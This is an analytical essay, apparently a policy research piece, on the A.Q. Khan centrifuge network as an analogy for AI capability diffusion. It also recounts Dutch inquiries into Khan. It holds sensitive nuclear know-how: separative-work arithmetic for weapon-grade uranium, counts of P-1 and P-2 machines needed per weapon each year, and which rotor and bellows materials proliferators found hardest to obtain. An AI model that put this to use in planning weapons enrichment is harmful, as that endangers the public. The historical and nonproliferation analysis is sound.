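# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of gas centrifuge technology, as a baseline for the spread of AI capability

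## Uranium enrichment, the gas centrifuge and the Khan network in outline

A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas at very high speed to separate uranium's isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. The nuclear power industry relies on centrifuges for reactor fuel. A government with enough of them can also make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon, so the few countries that had the technology around 1970 tried to keep it to themselves. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. From the late 1980s he and a network of suppliers passed the technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The episode has recently begun to interest people who study artificial intelligence (AI), another technology that begins with a few developers and then spreads.

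### Why the material is the hard part

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material, which sustains the explosive chain reaction, the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. The material can be plutonium or uranium, and for a long time each presented its own obstacle, as the Federation of American Scientists' centrifuge tutorial, *All Spun Up*, explains. Plutonium is made in a reactor and is then easy to separate, but a plutonium bomb is hard to design. The simplest uranium bomb just shoots one slug of uranium into another, but preparing the uranium required enormous, older gaseous diffusion plants that used a great deal of power. Centrifuges made the uranium much easier to get, and so put the simplest bomb within reach of states with only moderate technical skill.

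Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need a few percent. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, and anything from 20 percent upwards counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Natural uranium has roughly one atom of uranium-235 to 140 of the heavier uranium-238, whereas 90 percent material has nine to one. The ratio therefore has to rise about 1,260-fold, according to the US government's wartime history of the bomb project (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *Chapter IX. General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*). The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them depends on their difference in mass, which is three units in more than two hundred.

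### How a centrifuge and a cascade work

The heart of the machine is the rotor, a thin tube that spins about its long axis in a near-vacuum. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at modest temperatures. The spin presses the gas against the wall, and the heavier molecules crowd there slightly more than the lighter ones. Wood and colleagues give the size of the effect, for gas that has settled, as

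α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v² / 2RT]

where M₂ − M₁ is the difference in molecular weight, v the speed of the rotor wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At 400 metres per second and room temperature this comes to about 1.10, so the ratio of light to heavy uranium is some 10 percent higher at the axis than at the wall.

A countercurrent in the gas multiplies this separation. If one end of the tube is warmer than the other, the gas circulates, flowing one way along the axis and back along the wall. The lighter molecules spend a little more time in the inner stream and collect at one end, while the heavier ones collect at the other, and small tubes draw off the two fractions. Wood and colleagues put the separation factor of a typical machine with this countercurrent at 1.2 to 1.5, compared with no more than 1.004 for a stage of gaseous diffusion.

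That is still a long way from 1,260, and a single machine handles only milligrams of gas per second. Engineers therefore pipe many centrifuges together in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to increase the flow. If every stage multiplied the ratio by 1.3, a cascade would need at least 28 stages to reach weapons grade. With diffusion's factor of 1.004, the minimum is nearly 1,800. Wood and colleagues estimate 30 to 40 stages for a first-generation centrifuge.

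The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU), which engineers use to rate both machines and plants. It rests on a function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)], where x is the share of uranium-235 in a batch. The separative work in a job is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

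with P, W and F the kilograms of product, waste and feed. Suppose a plant starts from natural uranium and discards waste at 0.3 percent. A kilogram of 4 percent reactor fuel then takes about 5 SWU and a kilogram of 90 percent uranium about 193. But the early steps, when the operator has to sift a great mass of uranium-238, are the expensive ones. By the time the uranium has reached 4 percent, the plant has done about two-thirds of the work that 90 percent requires.

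A centrifuge plant built to make reactor fuel therefore needs little change to make material for bombs. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant sized for one commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for dozens of weapons a year. The switch can be quick because each machine holds only a few grams of gas. Operators can feed the low-enriched product back into the same cascade and begin producing HEU within days. The plant is also easy to hide, because it draws about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to a food services building, and leaks so little gas that the leaks can't be detected beyond a few kilometres.

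These properties make work harder for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear plants are not put to military use. Since its founding in 1957, the agency has had to both promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the agency cannot act against a violator itself, but reports violations and leaves action to the UN Security Council and member states. This works only if inspectors notice a diversion early enough for governments to respond.

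### From a Soviet camp to Urenco

Separating isotopes by centrifuge was first proposed in 1919. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first made it work in 1934, with chlorine, and during the Second World War the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, assigned him its centrifuge research. *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters 2003) recounts that one of the wartime machines ran for 93 days, while a longer one, over eleven feet long, broke down for reasons nobody established. The project ended the work in January 1944 in favour of other methods. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) notes that the United States had led the field and abandoned the technology while it was still immature.

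The fix came from prisoners. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist in Soviet captivity, worked on centrifuges in a group under the German physicist Max Steenbeck. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe’s Centrifuges*, drawing on Kemp's later research, lists three changes that made the difference. The rotor stood on the tip of a needle, like a toy top, with almost no friction. Loose bearings and weak damping let it find its own balance instead of forcing it to turn about a fixed line. And electromagnetic fields drove it, as in an electric motor. None of this called for special materials, and Kemp argues that most of the engineering was decades old, so that Beams could have had a working machine during the war. (Russian accounts give Zippe himself less of the credit, and Steenbeck and the Soviet engineers more.)

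Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, briefed American officials early in 1957, and rebuilt the machine at Beams's university between 1958 and 1960. He worked from memory because the Soviet authorities had kept his notes. The rebuilt centrifuge was 13 inches long, used less than 10 watts and produced 0.45 SWU a year. It moved gas to the next machine without external pumps, which made it easy to build into a cascade. His 1959 progress report was not secret, and neither was most comparable research in West Germany and the Netherlands.

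This alarmed US officials. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) uses declassified files to reconstruct what followed. American secrecy would achieve little while the Europeans published, so in July 1960 US officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for common secrecy rules. The West Germans feared that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, and they were furious when an account of the confidential talks appeared in a trade publication, but they classified the work in October 1960. The British had already classified theirs, and the Dutch did so early in 1961. There was no treaty, and the arrangement became known as a "gentlemen's agreement".

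The backers of secrecy knew it might fail. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing" but was "worth trying". Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, observed that the Germans had already published widely on gas flow and even on cascades, but had not released their practical know-how. The American team thought this know-how was the part still worth protecting.

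Ten years later, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to turn the secret technology into a business. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971. The text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), opens with the need for fuel for Europe's new power stations and commits the three governments to set up joint companies to supply it. A committee with one member from each country must agree unanimously before any information, licence or equipment goes abroad. The partners must also follow common secrecy rules and may not help any state without nuclear weapons to get them, and the joint companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium. Urenco, the consortium that grew out of the treaty, was founded in August 1971.

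### Khan and the four recipients

The following May, Khan took a job at FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. The designs he copied there became Pakistan's first two centrifuge types, the P-1, with an aluminium rotor, and the P-2, with a rotor of maraging steel, an especially strong alloy. Pakistan was the first recipient. The other three, Iran, Libya and North Korea, got their machines, parts or drawings from Pakistan's stocks and from the suppliers Khan had cultivated for his own programme. Iran calls its P-1 the IR-1. Khan's offer also reached Iraq, which suspected a sting and declined. The dates below come mainly from *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), which marks many of them as suspected and the North Korean ones as highly uncertain. Even the start of supply to Iran is disputed. Iran told the IAEA that it received its first drawings and components in 1987, while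 Laufer places the first components nearer 1989.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1972 | Khan starts work at FDO in the Netherlands |
| December 1975 | Khan leaves for Pakistan with copied designs and supplier contacts |
| April 1978 | Pakistan enriches uranium for the first time |
| Mid-1980s | Pakistan has enough HEU for a weapon |
| 1987 | Iran obtains its first centrifuge drawings |
| 1997 | Libya receives 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more |
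| About 1997 | Transfers to North Korea may have begun |
| October 2003 | Authorities stop a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya |
| February 2004 | Khan confesses on Pakistani television |

### Five milestones and one question

"Getting the centrifuge" can mean anything from owning a set of drawings to owning a bomb's worth of uranium. To keep the cases comparable, the same five milestones date every programme in what follows:

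1. Design in hand: the programme has drawings it can work from.
2. First working machine: a single centrifuge runs at speed and separates isotopes.
3. First working cascade: linked machines pass gas from stage to stage and enrich it further.
4. Production plant: enough cascades run to turn out enriched uranium in quantity.
5. Enough HEU for one weapon.

Many years can pass between the second step and the third. In February 1960 analysts at Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, saw no sign that anyone had "successfully run even two interconnected centrifuges", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research institute. They were not quite right, since Waters describes a two-machine test by the end of 1941. Still, a quarter of a century after Beams's first success, Western engineers had almost no experience with cascades.

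Reaching the fifth milestone is mostly a matter of scale. In 1960, Commission officials estimated that 500 kilograms of HEU would make about ten weapons, or 50 kilograms each, though better designs need less. At 193 SWU per kilogram, about 21,000 of Zippe's Virginia machines would have needed a year to produce 50 kilograms.

The diffusion lag is the time between one actor first having a capability and another having it. How long was the lag for the centrifuge, whose owners were trying to keep it to themselves, what set its pace, and is it a fair yardstick for AI? The comparison has some basis. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, with specialised chips in the place of centrifuges, but concedes that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make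 up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, whereas Pakistan still had to build a factory once it had Khan's drawings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds to a similar objection, that AI is intangible software, by arguing that governments can monitor training runs much as they can monitor enrichment. Such monitoring may help before a model exists, but it does nothing about copies of a model that has already been trained.

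A technology is separable if its benefits can be shared without passing on its dangerous capability. Nuclear power is separable to a useful degree, because a country can buy enriched fuel from Urenco and run its reactors for decades without owning a centrifuge, while the supplier keeps the machines and the knowledge of how to build them. But the buyer has to trust the supplier, and Wood and colleagues had not yet seen a state supply nuclear fuel to one of its enemies.

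## What building centrifuges requires: evidence from engineering

A country that buys enriched fuel learns nothing about how to enrich it. Khan's customers started further along, because they had drawings and in some cases finished machines to study. But to get a working plant, they still had to find the right metals, shape them accurately and keep hundreds or thousands of delicate machines running at once.

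Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes between a country gaining access to a technology and later putting it into production. Drawings provide only access. The ones Khan took were incomplete and partly wrong, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Engineers also could not tell from the drawings why the designers had chosen one material over another, or which changes to the design would be harmless. They could find out only by building machines and seeing which ones broke.

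What was missing is usually called tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and that drawings and manuals do not convey. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example from Iran, where many early centrifuges lost their balance and, in the words of the head of the country's atomic agency, "turned to powder". Engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the machines without gloves and leaving traces of sweat and skin on the parts, which were enough to unbalance a rotor. Carrigan thinks Iran lost a number of machines and probably some weeks as a result. The example is slightly odd, because "wear gloves" is easy to write down. Nobody had done so, and an experienced visitor could have fixed the problem in a minute, whereas a machinist's feel for a difficult metal takes much longer to pass on.

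Iraq's experience suggests how much visiting engineers can help. According to Carrigan, Iraq's own engineers had the specifications from a 1960 report by Zippe. Even so, Wood and colleagues write that the programme, which began in the summer of 1987, floundered until several disaffected German engineers came to its aid. Iraq then built a modified version of an old Urenco design, which it tested only days before the war of January 1991.

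### Why speed matters so much

The amount of work a centrifuge does depends above all on how fast its wall moves. Dirac, who derived the value function behind the SWU, also worked out the most that a single machine could do in a given time:

ΔU_max = (π/2) · L · Dρ · (ΔM·v² / 2RT)²

Here L is the rotor's length, ΔM is the difference in molecular weight, and v, R and T are as defined earlier. Dρ, the gas's rate of diffusion times its density, is nearly constant at a given temperature. The maximum work a rotor can do is proportional to its length and to the fourth power of its speed, so doubling the speed multiplies the maximum by sixteen.

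Real machines gain less than that, as Glaser (2008) explains in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*. The faster the rotor turns, the more tightly the gas packs against the wall, until the interior is nearly empty and the inner stream carries little gas. In very fast machines, output therefore grows only with about the square of the speed. Doubling the speed still roughly quadruples the output, which is more than a designer can gain by lengthening the tube.

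What limits the speed is the strength of the rotor itself. A spinning tube tries to fly apart, and the heavier its wall, the harder it pulls. Wood and colleagues give the limit, to a first approximation, as

v_max = √(σ/ρ)

where σ is the tensile strength of the wall material and ρ, this time, is the density of that material. If output goes with the square of the speed, it goes roughly in proportion to strength divided by density. This is why a steel rotor can beat an aluminium one. Steel is nearly three times as dense, but maraging steel is so strong that it more than makes up for its weight.

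The two Pakistani machines show the effect of speed on output. The aluminium P-1 descends from early Dutch designs. Glaser's sources imply an output of about 2 SWU a year, and the simulations in the same article give 2.5. The maraging-steel P-2 is a slightly modified German machine, and Glaser estimates its output at 5 to 6 SWU a year. The P-2 is shorter, which should reduce its output according to Dirac's formula, but its higher speed gives it more than twice the output of the P-1. These estimates come from outside the industry, and Glaser concedes that there is little data to check the models against because the research is secret.

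### The technical bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input or skill whose scarcity limits how fast a programme can progress. The table sorts the main requirements for building centrifuges by the kind of obstacle each presents. Most present more than one kind, so the sorting is a matter of judgement.

| What the plant needs | Main obstacle | Further obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rotors that survive high speed | Scarce material | Few workshops can shape it |
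| Precise, balanced parts | Machine tools | Tacit knowledge |
| Bearings | Tacit knowledge | Purchasable parts |
| Vacuum | Purchasable parts | Tacit knowledge |
| Electrical drives | Purchasable parts | Imported subcomponents |
| Clean uranium hexafluoride | A separate chemical plant, partly purchasable | Tacit knowledge |
| Many machines running together | Tacit knowledge | Purchasable control equipment |

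The rotor is the hardest component to buy. In October 2004 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported on a study of the Khan network by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. According to the study, the network had found a company in Malaysia to make aluminium rotors for the P-1, but apparently struggled to find anyone to make the P-2's steel rotors or its bellows, the flexible connectors between rotor segments. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that by the end of 2003 Libya had received a large number of P-2 components, but no maraging-steel rotor tubes or bellows from its main order.

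The P-1's rotor tubes are aluminium, but it also needs maraging steel for its bellows, according to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2012), by the UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran. Governments told the panel that Iran had tried to buy maraging steel, high-strength aluminium and carbon fibre abroad, among other goods. Iran's IR-2m, which is based on the P-2, has a carbon-fibre rotor instead of a steel one. It therefore needs carbon fibre of very high grade, which the panel singled out as a critical item for Iran's newer centrifuges.

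Making the parts accurately is also difficult. Albright and Hinderstein count roughly 100 different components in a P-2. A long, thin rotor also has natural frequencies at which it bends and shakes. The P-1 and P-2 both run above the lowest of these, so each machine has to pass through a dangerous speed every time it starts or stops. Bellows damp the vibration, but they add parts that have to be made and aligned. A rotor made of a single short tube can stay below the dangerous speed, and although it does less enrichment work, it is much easier to build.

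Pakistan had planned a centrifuge of this simpler kind but dropped it in favour of Khan's drawings. Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, while countries developing the simple type on their own averaged two. If that is right, the stolen design may have delayed Pakistan as well as saving it some time. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

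Factories can buy the machine tools for this work, and the tools need not be the best if the factory has good instructions. The Khan network bought machine tools and furnaces, mostly in or through Europe, for a workshop where Libya meant to make its own centrifuge components. Albright and Hinderstein note that this equipment was not necessarily on the list of controlled goods but would have been adequate, particularly because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions for almost all the parts.

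Drawings save the most time on bearings, because anyone with a later design starts with Zippe's solution to the problem that stopped Beams. A programme still needs practice to make the bearing well and set it up properly, but it needs only small quantities of material. The UN panel's list of attempted purchases included both magnets and lubricants.

Earlier experimenters had failed because uneven heat stirred the gas and remixed it. Beams's first centrifuge worked because a vacuum insulated the rotor from its surroundings. The principle is now well known, and the equipment is sold commercially. Iran's procurement included vacuum pumps, gauges, helium leak detectors and pressure transducers, which convert pressure into an electrical signal. In 2013 the United States reported another case to the UN Panel of Experts, this one involving vacuum pumps and equipment for test stands.

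Electrical drives are similar. The motor needs a current that alternates much faster than the mains supply, so every plant needs frequency converters as well as motors. Workshops in Turkey assembled both for the Khan network from subcomponents imported from Europe and elsewhere, then shipped them to Dubai under false papers, according to Dawn. A buyer who can't get an export licence may need a covert supply route like this one, but doesn't have to develop new technology.

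Making uranium hexafluoride requires a separate chemical plant. Libya's order from Khan for a complete centrifuge plant therefore also covered a supply of the gas and the means to make more. The gas is also corrosive. One of the two sample P-2s that Libya received in 2000 lacked the final coating that protects the metal, so Libya could not have used it for enrichment. Wood and colleagues explain that the gas must also not condense on the rotor wall, because this would unbalance the rotor and make it crash.

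Buying equipment helps least with running the machines together. Centrifuges tend to fail while they are speeding up or slowing down, and a plant has thousands of them. Much of the equipment that monitors them is ordinary. Customs officers in one country intercepted programmable controllers and pressure transducers on their way to Iran, and the UN panel found that every item it saw fell below the thresholds for export control and had other industrial uses. The operators' skill is harder to measure from outside, but the output of Iran's plants gives some idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2009) put the output of an IR-1, Iran's version of the P-1, at about 0.5 SWU a year. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) calculates about 0.8 from inspectors' reports. So after some eighteen years of running cascades, Iran was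 getting less than half the output that Glaser's figures suggest. Poorly made parts may explain some of the gap and poor operation the rest, but output figures alone cannot separate the two.

### How many machines make one weapon a year

The number of machines a country needs follows from a short division. Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, uses 202 SWU for each kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent. That is a little more than the 193 SWU for 90 percent material. A weapon that compresses its uranium with explosives needs about 25 kilograms:

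25 kg × 202 SWU per kg ≈ 5,000 SWU

This work would take a year with 2,500 P-1s at 2 SWU a year each, or with 1,000 P-2s at 5 SWU each. A government would need twice as many of either to produce the material in six months, or to produce the 50 kilograms that Holdren allows for the simplest kind of uranium bomb.

Published estimates of the enrichment work differ. A separate analysis by Iran Watch gives about 19,460 SWU for five weapons, or 3,900 each. The Federation of American Scientists gives 6,400 SWU for 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium. That is 230 SWU per kilogram, about what one would expect if the plant's waste contained 0.2 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.3, because extracting more uranium-235 from the ore takes more work. The table shows how many machines each estimate implies.

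| Machine and yearly output | 3,900 SWU per weapon | 5,000 SWU per weapon | 6,400 SWU per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 as rated, 2 SWU | 1,950 | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| P-1 as run in Iran, 0.8 SWU | 4,875 | 6,250 | 8,000 |
| P-2 as rated, 5 SWU | 780 | 1,000 | 1,280 |

The middle column agrees with the Washington Institute's rule of thumb, taken from unclassified American information, that 5,000 P-1s could make enough material for one bomb in around six months. That rule evidently assumes the machines work as rated. At the performance Iran actually achieved, the number needed is two and a half times as high. This difference is larger than the one between the low and high estimates of the enrichment work a weapon requires, so the number of machines depends more on how well a country runs its P-1s than on exactly how much uranium its bomb contains.

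There is less evidence about how P-2s perform outside Europe. Iran Watch puts the IR-2m at 4 to 5 SWU a year, but it derives that figure from the P-2's capacity rather than from inspectors' data, so the figure isn't an independent check. If Iran's experience with the P-1 is any guide, a new owner would probably need well over 1,000 P-2s.

The division also assumes that no work is wasted between machines. Wood and colleagues modelled a plant of about 5,900 P-1s that starts from natural uranium and feeds its own product back in for further enrichment. In their model, the plant makes about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, while the division predicts 60 to 70. A plant designed for weapons material from the start would waste less.

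The change from aluminium to maraging steel therefore cuts the number of machines by more than half. That leaves fewer rotors to balance and fewer machines to keep running, but 1,000 P-2s still contain about 100,000 components, including the rotors, which Khan's suppliers found hardest to get. Later designs reduced the number of machines needed much further. At 50 SWU each, Holdren's figure for a typical modern commercial machine, about 100 would be enough for one weapon a year. With the American Centrifuge, which Glaser lists at 330 to 350 SWU, about 15 would be enough.

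### The size of the plant and its power supply

Gaseous diffusion, the older method, pushes the gas through barriers with hundreds or thousands of large compressors. According to Kemp, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought that in 2014 such a plant might cost as little as $20 million and take a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians to build.

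That comparison somewhat overstates the centrifuge's advantage, because Oak Ridge served a much larger programme than one weapon a year. Power per square metre is a fairer measure, and the difference is still large. Wood and colleagues give about 10,000 watts for a diffusion plant and 160 for a centrifuge plant.

The total electricity demand is also small. Holdren gives 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU for modern centrifuges, so 5,000 SWU would take 500,000 to 750,000 kilowatt-hours, an average load of roughly 60 to 85 kilowatts over a year. Zippe's small Virginia machines were less efficient, but doing the same work with them would still have required only about 110 kilowatts.

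Estimates of the floor space vary more. Wood and colleagues think that a building of 500 square metres could hold about 2,000 P-1s. Iran Watch estimates that 1,000 centrifuges would take up about two and a half basketball courts, which is more than four times as much room per machine. Better machines need less space. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, from the Wisconsin Project, estimates that the IR-2m at its nominal capacity does the work of the IR-1 in about one-fifth of the space. On any of these figures, the building would pass for a small factory or a warehouse. Foreign governments have a better chance of noticing what goes into the building than the building itself, since a country that cannot make its own maraging steel, vacuum pumps or frequency converters has to order them from abroad.

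## From the Netherlands to Pakistan: evidence from investigations and participants

Pakistan placed its orders mainly in Europe, and it knew which firms to ask because Khan had spent more than three years inside the Dutch centrifuge programme. In 1979 Dutch officials investigated his time there, and Dutch journalists, judges and ministers have argued about the findings ever since. The record for Pakistan itself is thinner, consisting largely of participants' memories and foreign governments' files, which show when those governments noticed something, not necessarily when it happened.

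### What Khan could see at FDO

The Fysisch Dynamisch Onderzoekslaboratorium (FDO) in Amsterdam employed Khan to research metals for the centrifuge project. He was formally on its staff from May 1972 until March 1976, a few months after he had left for Pakistan. A secret Dutch report of July 1979 concluded that he had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge. The broadcaster VPRO obtained the report and quoted from it in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (VPRO 2005).

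FDO needed English versions of some reports on how to manufacture centrifuge parts, and Khan volunteered his wife as the translator. He used this arrangement to take the reports home, including some that the Dutch authorities had classified as confidential. A handwritten list of his assignments shows that from 1975 the translation work covered a centrifuge called the 4M. He also studied metals for the 4M and examined its cascades' pipe joints, which FDO was welding with explosives. The welding work brought visits from Henk Slebos, a Dutchman who later became one of Khan's main suppliers.

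The 4M matters because it was the most advanced Dutch design of 1979, and Dutch governments had always maintained that Khan took only outdated ones. The secret report said only that he could have seen the drawings. VPRO treats this as a certainty. The list shows that he worked on the machine, but not that he took the whole design to Pakistan. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* for the view that some parts of the P-1 resemble the 4M. The newsletter also lists the CNOR, the SNOR and the G-2 as other models whose technology Khan is thought to have stolen. The P-1 may well be an early Dutch machine with a few later features.

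In January 2006 members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, pressed ministers on what Khan had taken. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, said that nobody knew exactly. He thought Khan had probably taken knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and contacts with them rather than blueprints. A Green member, Farah Karimi, objected that inspectors in Iran had found drawings that seemed to match the Dutch ones. Brinkhorst replied that nothing since 1979 had indicated that blueprints were stolen. His answer is hard to reconcile with the drawings that physicists in Pakistan examined in 1976, unless he meant only the original sheets. Khan had no need to steal those, because he could take papers home and was looking for a photographer.

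Brinkhorst is easier to believe about the suppliers. The ministries had published the 1979 inquiry only the month before, after removing the names of the firms. He explained that the names, together with the descriptions of parts, would have amounted to a kind of shopping list. If such a list still seemed dangerous after 26 years, it must have been very useful to Pakistan in 1976.

He also argued in his defence that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s, but the secrecy arrangements dated from 1960, as Burr notes in *Maintain Impediments* (2019). FDO had rules but did not apply them to a colleague its staff liked.

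### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had needed a security check before he could work with centrifuge material, and he was surprised that Khan saw so much of it. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), the Dutch interior ministry's review of Veerman's treatment, gives the most careful chronology of what he did about it. In 1975 he twice phoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. It is unknown whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter in his supervisor's car, but only in general terms, because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well.

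By September 1976 it was clear that Khan was not coming back, and the parent company's directors asked Veerman to a meeting. An officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, also attended. This time Veerman told them specifically that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and that he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. In the middle of 1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan, now in Pakistan, asked him for photographs of state secrets. According to Veerman, a director asked for the letter several times and said it would be better to burn it. Veerman kept it and gave it to the security service in 1979.

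That letter may be the best evidence of how much was missing from what Khan took. About eighteen months after leaving, when he had his own laboratory, he was still writing to a photographer in Amsterdam for details.

Dutch officials had taken some notice of Khan. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, told the Tweede Kamer that a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had him moved off centrifuge work in 1975. A limited inquiry then found no grounds for doing more. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister at the time and later prime minister, gave another explanation for why the Dutch did not stop Khan when he spoke on Dutch radio in 2005. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he said the CIA had wanted Khan left free so that it could follow him. Donner said his ministry's files contained no trace of such a request. Lubbers was speaking thirty years after the event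 and no known document supports him, so his account remains possible but unproven.

Donner also argued that prosecutors could not have acted earlier, because firm evidence began to appear only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. He said the public prosecutor had never been in contact with Veerman. The security service had been in contact with Veerman in September 1976, and FDO's managers saw Khan's letter the following summer, but nobody passed this information to the people who could have used it.

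FDO applied in October 1977 for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. The Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority, took up the case four decades later. In July 2020 it found it plausible that his reports had led FDO first to change his duties and then to dismiss him, as a minister told the Tweede Kamer (2020) that September. The authority could examine only the employer, not the state. In 1986 the National Ombudsman had examined a narrower question, whether Veerman lost his job because he gave information to the security service, and found no direct connection.

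Veerman believed that the state had harmed him too. In the Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), he said that he had been arrested, held in an Amsterdam prison and questioned for three days. The interior ministry found a summons to testify there on 16 February 1983, but no record of an arrest or of a hearing lasting several days. He remembered about thirty interviews with the security service and the police, while the service's file shows three with the service. Although the ministry was reviewing the state's own conduct and many of the papers were gone, his memory was clearly unreliable on details.

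This affects how much can be concluded from Veerman's earliest warnings. A note in the security service's file confirms the meeting of September 1976. The 1979 inquiry treated that meeting as his first warning, nine months after Khan had gone, although the whistleblowers' authority later accepted the anonymous calls of 1975 as well. Only those calls came in time to stop Khan from leaving, and they were vague. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the case, doubts that taking Veerman seriously would have been enough, but thinks that better work by the security service might have been.

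### The inquiry and the trial

The affair became public in 1979, when the German television channel ZDF reported that Khan had learned secret processes in Amsterdam and was building a similar plant in Pakistan. British ministers were angry that the Dutch had told them nothing for years. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 December 1979 vol 975 c531W* (1979), Margaret Thatcher raised the affair with the Dutch prime minister in December and was assured that the Dutch were doing everything possible to prevent a repetition.

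The Bos working group, made up of officials from several ministries, completed its inquiry in October 1979. In February 1980 parliament received an adapted version of the report that did not mention the 4M. The original, *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), became public only after a quarter of a century. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear energy, quotes the main conclusions. The group could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them to a foreign power, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him, and that this had saved "considerable" time in setting up a pilot plant. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, goes well beyond the official wording and reports that the inquiry found Khan had smuggled blueprints out of the country.

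Prosecutors announced a case in February 1981, but they issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not have handed Khan over. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret centrifuge data and sentenced him to four years. Khan appealed, and on 28 March 1985 the appeal court annulled the verdict because the summons had gone to an address where he was not staying. The court did not review the evidence or find him innocent.

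The prosecutor dropped the case against Khan in August 1985, according to the Dutch archives inspectorate's *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (Rijksarchiefinspectie 2005). Kernenergie in Nederland dates the decision not to try him again to June 1986. Donner also spoke of 1986, after officials had taken another look, so both dates may be right. He explained that a new trial would probably have convicted Khan in his absence again, and that nobody knew where to send the summons. But Khan did return to the Netherlands on at least three visits, which the Dutch government allowed on humanitarian grounds, and in December 1988 police detained and expelled him.

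The criminal file on Khan was the best chance of establishing what he took, but when two of the judges who had convicted him asked to see it in 2004, the archivist could not find it. The Dutch state archives inspectorate (Rijksarchiefinspectie) could trace only the verdict and the appeal ruling. The core of the file should have been kept permanently, but clerks may have destroyed it under a rule for dropped cases, or someone may have borrowed it and never returned it.

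### Building the machines in Pakistan

The Pakistani side is harder to check. In *Eating Grass*, a history of the programme, Feroz Khan (2012) warns that the government keeps its national archives closed and that the participants still disagree. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and A.Q. Khan's laboratory became bitter rivals, and veterans of each have talked up their own successes and played down the other side's.

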